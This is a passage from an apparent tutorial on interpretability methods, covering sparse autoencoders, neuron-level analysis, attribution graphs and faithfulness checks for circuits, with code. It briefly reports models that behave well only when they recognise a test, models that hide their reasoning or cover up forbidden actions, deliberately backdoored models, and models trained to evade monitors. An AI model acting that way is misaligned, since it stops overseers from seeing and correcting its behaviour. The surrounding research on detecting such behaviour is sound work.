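Conmy and colleagues' ACDC code and Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG package both use TransformerLens, but they predate TransformerBridge. The safest way to run them with version 3 is to load the model as a HookedTransformer. An older project may also need the library version it was written for. The attribution example above uses only ordinary hooks, so it is easier to move to the bridge, but its estimates there should be checked against a few actual patches.

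Edge methods need access to more of the model's internal values than this example does. They have to record each head's output separately, and the gradients at each head's query, key and value inputs. A tool that records only the combined output of an attention layer can't score edges between individual heads.

Combining tools is still awkward. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding, testing and using circuits, notes that most methods have their own repositories and incompatible file formats. It identifies preparing matched pairs of clean and corrupted prompts as the main practical obstacle to studying new tasks. Gradients speed up the search, but the researcher still has to write those pairs.

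## Working with features and neurons

Suppose that copying one head's output from the nurse prompt into the engineer prompt raises the logit of " she". The patch replaces all 64 of the head's numbers at once, so the score doesn't show whether the head carries a signal for "female" or one for "works in a hospital". Patching an MLP is even less precise, because its output combines the contributions of 3,072 neurons. In the name task, Wang and colleagues separated two signals by writing prompts that changed a name but not its position, or its position but not the name. This method works only for distinctions the researcher has already thought of.

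The alternative is to split an activation into smaller units. Neurons are the obvious choice. Many researchers gave up on them because, as Anthropic described it, each concept involves many neurons and each neuron is involved in many concepts, and they trained sparse autoencoders to find better units. Several studies from 2026 argue that training these autoencoders is often unnecessary.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

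A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that a researcher trains on activations from one point in a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code f, a much longer list of numbers that are nearly all zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from the code:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and f_i is that feature's strength in the current activation. In the simplest design, training minimises

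loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the sum penalises codes with many or large entries. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the sum by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match, without making the code sparser.

Take a dictionary of three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and an activation of (3, 4). With λ = 1 and no biases, three possible codes compare as follows:

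| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of code | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours one well-chosen feature over two, as intended, but it also lowers that feature's strength in the best code from 5 to 4.5. Newer designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest entries (TopK) or by removing entries below a learned threshold (JumpReLU), without penalising the size of the entries that remain.

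Features have no labels after training, so a researcher, or more often another language model, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes one. A convincing label can still be worthless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs among the methods that can give plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

The reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, is the part of x that the decoder fails to rebuild. Researchers measure how much this error affects the model's loss by replacing x with x̂ and running the rest of the model. A common score, "loss recovered", compares the resulting loss with the loss when x is set to zero. If the normal loss is 3, setting x to zero raises it to 10, and replacing x with x̂ raises it to 3.35, then the loss recovered is 95%.

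That figure is flattering, because zeroing a layer's entire stream is an easy baseline to beat. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) suggested asking how much less training would have produced an equally bad model. He extrapolated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs at OpenAI, basically agreed but wanted a separate measure of how well people can explain the features. Nanda replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

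### Using an SAE with TransformerLens

SAELens, which replaced TransformerLens for this work, trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and loads published ones. The example uses an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream entering layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It has 24,576 features, 32 for each dimension of the stream, and about 38 million parameters, nearly a third as many as GPT-2 small.

```python
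from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb",
    sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre", device="cpu")

name = "blocks.8.hook_in"
x = clean_cache[name]
f = sae.encode(x)               # (1, 5, 24576)
error = x - sae.decode(f)       # (1, 5, 768)

f_corrupted = sae.encode(corrupted_cache[name])
gap = f[0, -1] - f_corrupted[0, -1]
feature = gap.argmax().item()
```

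The two caches come from the earlier patching experiment, which used compatibility mode. That mode matters here because Bloom trained the SAE on a model in which TransformerLens had centred the weights that write to the residual stream. The bridge's raw activations have a different mean, so the SAE would still encode them, but less accurately. The SAE's identifier contains the tensor's old hook name, while the bridge uses its new one.

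The last line finds the feature whose strength at "that" falls most between the nurse prompt and the engineer prompt. It may have nothing to do with the pronoun, so the next step is to patch it:

```python
def patch_feature(x, hook):
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, -1] -= gap[feature] * sae.W_dec[feature]
    return x

patched = model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=[(name, patch_feature)])
print(logit_diff(patched) - clean_diff)
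```

The function changes x along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged, including the reconstruction error. Returning `sae.decode(f)` with one entry of `f` changed would also remove that error, so the experiment would measure the combined effect of two changes.

The SAE's error is worth patching separately. If replacing the clean error with the corrupted one changes the logit difference about as much as replacing the whole residual stream, the SAE has missed what the model uses, and its features can't explain the result.

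### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. To follow a computation through an MLP, researchers use a transcoder, which has a sparse code like an SAE's but is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's features then replace the MLP's neurons in the analysis. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

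A transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so multiplying one feature's write direction by another's read direction gives a fixed weight between them. These weights can be misleading. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* expands a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million such weights. The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight exists only because many connections share a 256-dimensional residual stream. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, but those weights couldn't be identified by size alone.

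An attribution graph narrows the question to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and circuit-tracer is an open-source library for building such graphs in open-weight models. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation scales.
2. Replace every MLP with its transcoder, and add the reconstruction error back as a separate node so that the outputs match the original's exactly.
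3. Hold the attention patterns, normalisation scales and errors fixed. Every remaining path from one feature to the next is then linear.
4. Work back from the most likely output tokens, calculate the edges, and discard the nodes that contribute least.

An edge is the source feature's activation times the total weight of the direct paths from it to the target. In an invented graph for "The nurse said that", suppose a "nursing" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a later "female person" feature:

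| Input to "female person" | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Nursing" feature | 1.2 |
| Token embeddings | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction errors | 0.5 |
| Bias | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 |

According to this graph, switching off "nursing" would lower the input to "female person" from 1.8 to 0.6. The errors supply 0.5 of the total, and the graph doesn't show where that 0.5 comes from.

The prediction holds exactly only in the frozen model. To check it, the researcher changes the feature in the original model and measures the effect on later features and the output:

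```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel, attribute

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
graph = attribute(prompt="The nurse said that", model=model)

logits, activations = model.feature_intervention(
    "The nurse said that", [(layer, position, feature, 0.0)])
```

The values of `layer`, `position` and `feature` come from the graph. circuit-tracer can freeze attention during the intervention, which tests the graph's arithmetic, or let it recompute, which tests whether the model's behavior matches the graph. It runs on TransformerLens by default. The alternative, `backend="nnsight"`, supports more models but is slower and more experimental. The TransformerLens backend was written for HookedTransformer, so it may need a separate environment from a project that uses the bridge.

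The best-known check comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

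Freezing attention hides part of the mechanism in the name task, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention patterns can show "Mary" reaching the output through a name mover, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John", which is most of what Wang and colleagues set out to explain. Path patching between heads is the better tool for that kind of mechanism.

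### Google DeepMind's negative results

By early 2025 SAEs had become the field's main research programme, with little evidence that they did any practical job better than simpler tools. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the interpretability team that Nanda leads at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were better at detecting harmful intent in prompts to a chat model. The team trained classifiers on one set of prompts and tested them on prompts of a different kind, where a classifier built on a few meaningful features should have had an advantage.

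An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature fitted even the training set well. A probe on about 20 features fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs specifically on chat data closed about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x were also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information before anyone chose a feature.

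Tests on other tasks gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on 113 classification datasets, including under conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that simple baselines also beat SAEs at steering a model towards a chosen concept.

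The main reply is that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, while these tests use known ones. If a researcher already has labelled examples of harmful prompts, a probe can use the labels directly, while an SAE must have learned the concept without them. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). Supporters could also point to an auditing exercise at Anthropic that year, in which three of four teams, partly by using SAEs, found an objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. But those three teams could also search the training data, so the exercise doesn't show that the SAEs were needed.

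The reply is fair, and it limits the negative results to concepts a researcher can already name. But it doesn't address the finding about lost information, which would also hamper a search for unknown concepts. DeepMind's team kept SAEs as one tool among several but made basic research on them a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and colleagues described a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully decomposing models to near-term safety work, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

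### The case for returning to neurons

Neurons have two advantages over learned features. They require no extra training to find, and they leave no reconstruction error because the MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a bias. Researchers had favoured features only because neurons seemed uninterpretable.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) challenged the belief that a circuit made of neurons has to be much larger than one made of SAE features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Using gradient-based attribution, they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. About a hundred neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. They also traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and found small groups of neurons for individual steps.

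Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the broader criticism of superposition in October, in an informal essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the original evidence for superposition, a car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal seemed to spread over dog neurons. He now argues that he and Olah misread that evidence. They had assumed that later neurons recover the car signal from the mixture, but he finds none that do, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

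He also retrained the network, whose last layer had almost no readable neurons, using architectural changes that help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the new last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks pack unrelated things together when they run out of room, the smaller versions' neurons should have mixed more unrelated things instead.

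Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that come to detect more things by association. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The examples look unrelated to someone who sees only the final neuron.

For language models, his estimates come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately, as two "poles", because newer models compute a neuron's activation as a product:

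activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(g · x) is a gate that stays close to zero unless g · x is clearly positive. When the gate is open, the sign of u · x determines whether the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream or subtracts it. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

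The companion paper is more systematic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in three ways:

- They set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero in each forward pass. The loss rose by 2.9%.
- They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the others in its causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare extra mode for tornadoes.
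- AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it. From the description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a switched-off neuron with activations simulated from its description recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.

Random text is an easy comparison because a passage about Colorado has little in common with an arbitrary one. The simulation result is stronger evidence, although it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter, since neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

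A neuron can respond to many kinds of text, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to read those vectors. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

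In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The true rate could be higher, because the lens may miss a second concept that has no single-token name. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

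The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their activating passages, descriptions and lens readings, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, much as SAE features had lost to probes. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

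The auditing results are more relevant to bias. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors or other hidden behaviours. The comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. It works because fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so a neuron's description from the base model still applies. An SAE trained on the base model may not carry over to the fine-tuned model in the same way, and may reconstruct its activations less well.

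### Objections to the neuron studies

Most of Goodfire's sparsity evidence comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. For each, the post finds how many of the most active neurons the model needs on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Within every family of ordinary, non-expert models the share fell with size, but the number rose:

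| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Gemma 3's share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, so even the largest version needs far more than the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire's figure excludes its model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the experiment left intact. Counting that expert raises the share kept to about 18%, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sent similar tokens to the same expert.

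These figures weaken the claim that a whole model is sparse enough to read, since nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for one token. They don't contradict Arora and colleagues' circuits of about a hundred neurons, because a model computes many things besides agreement at each token. They also don't test Cammarata's 90%, because the number of neurons a model needs doesn't show whether each has a single function.

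testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. The point of understanding a model is to anticipate what it does in unusual situations, and a neuron that looks tidy on ordinary text might behave otherwise on jailbreaks, nonsense, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For an audit this is a practical worry, and the remedy is to test a neuron's description on the prompts under study.

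Where superposition occurs also remains open. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons, where she expects interference to cause too much noise. This would reconcile most of the findings above, since the neurons could be readable while the residual stream still packs many features into few dimensions, which causes the misleading "utions" weight. However, the study of that weight treats MLP neurons as polysemantic and finds that weights between transcoder features are generally easier to interpret.

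### Choosing a unit

Attention heads are the right unit to study when the question is how information moves from one word to another. If a patching sweep shows that the information distinguishing "nurse" from "engineer" moves from the occupation to "that", only attention can have moved it, and patching individual heads will show which ones did. Patching a neuron or an SAE feature at a single position can't show this.

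Once the sweep points to an MLP, its neurons are now the sensible place to start. Studying them takes only an ordinary hook and the attribution method from the previous section, and the layer's 3,072 neurons account for everything in its output that changes with the prompt. But the recent evidence comes mainly from newer models with gated MLPs, so researchers working on GPT-2 small should expect more neurons they can't interpret and should check each description by intervening on the neuron.

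For a concept known in advance, such as gender, a linear probe or the average difference between matched prompts gives a direction with less work than an SAE, and probably a better one. Learned features are worth the extra work when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, such as when asking which properties of an occupation other than gender affect the pronoun. They can also give a shorter explanation when a hundred neurons each contribute a little to the same thing. Before relying on that explanation, the researcher should patch the reconstruction error by itself, because a short list of features explains little if most of the effect comes from the error.

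## Checking whether a circuit finding holds

A circuit claim usually consists of heads, neurons or features, some connections between them, and a faithfulness score. The score is easy to misread because it depends on how the researcher measured it.

### Changing the way of measuring

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices behind any score for how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves. The researcher has to decide how large the units are, whether to replace whole components or single edges, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. The test can also damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and it can intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Wang and colleagues' test of the name circuit and the one in Conmy and colleagues' ACDC paper both damage everything outside the circuit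 in a clean run, but they differ in the other four choices:

| Choice | Name circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| What the test replaces | Whole components | Single edges |
| Replacement | Average activation | Activation from the corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | Specific ones | All |

Miller and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant changes of this kind can greatly alter a score, and concluded that the score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit. For instance, the name circuit's score rises from 87% to 116% when activations from corrupted prompts replace averages.

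The choice between replacing components and replacing edges matters most when a claim includes connections, because only replacing edges tests them. Suppose again that head A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and also feeds head B, which adds 3. A researcher proposes the circuit A → B → output, which omits A's direct path to the output. A test that replaces components leaves both heads alone, so the logit difference stays at 5 and the circuit scores 100%. A test that replaces edges corrupts the omitted path, so the difference falls to 3 and the score to 60%.

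The replacement value can determine whether a component seems to matter. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. No replacement value is neutral, so a main result is more convincing if it holds with at least two. A single high score is weak evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers inflated two common measures without changing the predictions or the explanations.

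### Consistency across prompts and specificity to a task

A faithful circuit may still contain components that matter for only some prompts, or that the model needs for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

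One study built a circuit for each task from 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, it kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, and the task circuit consisted of every component kept for at least half of the prompts. The study then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. It ran the whole procedure with attention heads and whole MLPs as the components, then repeated it with single neurons. It also used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

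| Measure | Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | Heads and MLPs, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The specificity gap is the accuracy a model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the two losses were nearly equal, and much the same components recurred across both prompts and tasks. Removing a task's neurons hurt that task far more than others, but few neurons recurred across its prompts. The name task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across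 prompts.

Some of the overlap between tasks follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLPs, and MLPs made up more than 90% of EAP-IG's circuits for the Gemma models. Any two sets of 20 MLPs chosen from 26 share at least 14, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads, one of which mainly attends to the start-of-text token. These components are probably general-purpose. Li and Subramani note that such sharing may be a real and useful property of models, but it makes a large drop in accuracy weak evidence about any one task.

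Ablating only the components that two task circuits did not share still usually damaged other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablation removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The two attribution methods also produced different circuits for the same task. Their circuits of heads and MLPs had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the list of components more than the choice of task did.

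Researchers should test a proposed circuit on at least one unrelated task. If removing a proposed pronoun circuit also makes the model much worse at addition, the researcher has probably found parts that the model needs for almost any prompt.

### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrow the term "identifiability" from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if a fixed standard of validity leaves only one candidate. Even very small networks can fail this test. Take one that should answer 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It has two hidden neurons,

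h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

and it answers 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ is above 0.5. One explanation is that h₁ detects "at least one", h₂ detects "both", and the network answers 1 if h₁ is active without h₂. Another is that h₁ counts the ones and h₂ corrects the count when it reaches two. Both explanations give the right answer for all four inputs. Patching can't separate them either, because copying a neuron's value from any input to any other produces an answer that both predict.

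Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of task and enumerated the possible explanations. They found many circuits that each performed the task perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a given circuit. Larger networks had far more possible explanations.

It is less clear whether this matters as much in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied prompt statistics but kept the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The searches returned circuits with different components that did the same job. The paper calls this phantom specialisation, because the circuits look specialised for different inputs but are interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* instead varied reasonable choices in the analysis, and its circuits were not interchangeable.

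Two different lists of components therefore don't show that a model has two mechanisms, nor do they show that the difference is harmless. A researcher can investigate both questions by testing each circuit on the prompts used to find the other. It also helps to report the model's confidence in its answers, because *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families and found that alternative groups were common when confidence was low and less common when it was high.

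This is a serious problem for an audit, because if an auditor submits one circuit as evidence, an opponent may make equally defensible choices and find another. Unless the researcher has ruled out alternatives, "a circuit" for a behaviour is more accurate than "the circuit".

### Directions that work by an unused route

Patching a single direction carries a further risk, especially if a researcher trained that direction to maximize its effect. Suppose a layer has three neurons with values (x, 0, x), and the output is the third value plus twice the second. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The output doesn't depend on the first neuron, even though that neuron also equals x. Changing the second neuron would change the output, but its value is always 0.

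We can now patch a run with x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, using a run with x = 5 as the source. The runs differ by 4 on the first neuron and by 0 on the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to work perfectly, although it doesn't change the third neuron, which normally determines the output.

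*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described this illusion and predicted that it would be common in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' space have no effect on the output. The paper reported a misleading direction of this kind in the name task, along with a direction in the residual stream that it described as genuine.

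The check removes the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, then patches with what is left. In the example, only the second neuron remains. It is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. A direction along the third neuron would keep its full effect.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed the argument in a 2024 reply. They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the paper's definition, and attributed the cases reported in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Their first point is a good reason not to reject a direction just because it has an unread part, since training doesn't keep real signals out of those dimensions. The check is still worth running because it takes little work, and a direction that keeps its effect without the unread part is much easier to defend.

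### Baselines

The effect of removing a circuit means little without a comparison. Li and Subramani compared each task circuit with a random set of the same number of heads and MLPs from outside the circuit. Their Boolean logic circuits were consistent across prompts, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set.

The code below makes a similar comparison for a set of heads in GPT-2 small. `circuit` is a list of layer and head numbers, such as `[(7, 4), (9, 9)]`, and the other variables are those from the patching experiments:

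```python
import random

def damage(heads):
    hooks = []
    for layer in {l for l, h in heads}:
        name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
        chosen = [h for l, h in heads if l == layer]
        def swap(z, hook, name=name, chosen=chosen):
            z = z.clone()
            z[:, :, chosen] = corrupted_cache[name][:, :, chosen]
            return z
        hooks.append((name, swap))
    patched = model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=hooks)
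    return (clean_diff - logit_diff(patched)).item()

others = [(l, h) for l in range(12) for h in range(12)
          if (l, h) not in circuit]
observed = damage(circuit)
chance = [damage(random.sample(others, len(circuit)))
          for _ in range(200)]
print(sum(d >= observed for d in chance))
```

If 40 of the 200 random sets of heads do at least as much damage as the circuit, the circuit's effect is not unusual. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the circuit makes the test stricter, because heads near the output may have larger direct effects regardless of their function.

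Comparing a circuit's heads with random sets of heads can be circular. The search selects the heads with the largest effects on its own prompts, so they will almost always outperform random heads on those prompts. The comparison needs prompts that were not used in the search, preferably with a new sentence template, because changing only the names in an old template is a much easier test.

Another baseline is the same architecture with random weights. If a method explains this untrained network as persuasively as the trained one, its explanation can't be evidence of something the model learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues found that several methods fail this test.

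A claim about how transformers solve a task should hold for models trained with several different seeds. The seed sets the random starting weights and often the order of the training data. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models with different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently responded to the same inputs. Stanford researchers have published five versions of GPT-2 small with different seeds, which TransformerLens can load. An auditor investigating one deployed model can skip this test but shouldn't extend the finding to other models.

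Finally, the researcher should compare the circuit with the simplest rule that fits the outputs. For the name task, this rule might be "choose the name that appears once". The circuit adds to the rule if it predicts something the rule doesn't. Elhage and colleagues' analysis of one-layer models does this by predicting mistakes such as "keep … in bay", which the correct phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" alone give little reason to expect.

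### What full reverse engineering is worth

According to Leo Gao, then a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that researchers can devise. Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to pass such tests or to aim for something more modest.

Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the more modest aim in December 2025, proposing to judge research by proxy tasks. These are objective tasks chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards a practical goal. Their main example came from Anthropic, whose tests had found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. In his talk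 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda noted that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

The DeepMind team also criticised its own work on SAEs in 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately a sparse code could rebuild activations, without knowing how small the error had to be for the SAE to be useful. It learned far more from tests on practical tasks. The team did not call full reverse engineering useless and could not rule out that it would succeed with more time. One commenter on its post objected that this kind of planning discourages important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world.

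Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Another is that AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. The team still plans some basic research on how models think and generalise.

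Gao defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay also from December 2025. He compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements, because it exposes wrong assumptions a researcher would not have thought to test. He also expects methods that people understand to keep working on future models, or at least to fail with some warning.

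His main evidence is a set of models that OpenAI trained from scratch with sparse connections. In these models, about half a dozen attention channels and neurons explain behaviours roughly as complex as the name task, while the heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 1,664 channels in total. The sparse circuits also pass a harder faithfulness test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data. But they come from models built to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses the approach will extend to existing models, though the experiments did not test this.

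A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal is attainable, since no person can keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Checking only the relevant part doesn't solve this, because the answer could still depend on something elsewhere in the model. The commenter had once been more optimistic, but cited self-repair and negative heads as practical obstacles. Another commenter argued that monitoring without full understanding is also limited, because developers who train or select models to pass a monitor may teach them to evade it.

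Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly would make full understanding look more achievable, but Nanda disputes its conclusion. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

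For existing large models, the evidence favors the pragmatic side, because simple methods have already produced usable results. A researcher can also test a narrow claim without understanding the rest of the model, for example by showing that removing three heads weakens a pronoun preference on new prompts and leaves grammar intact.

### A checklist for readers

1. Does the paper specify all six choices behind its faithfulness score, and does the result hold with a second replacement value? If it claims particular connections, did it test edges?
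2. How much damage do random sets of the same size and type do?
3. Were the test prompts, and at least one template, new to the search?
4. What happens to an unrelated task when the circuit is gone?
5. Does another search method or sample of prompts find a similar circuit, or at least an interchangeable one?
6. If the finding is a direction, does it still work without the part that later weights can't read?
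7. What does the circuit predict that a simple description of the outputs would not?

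## Locating the components behind biased predictions

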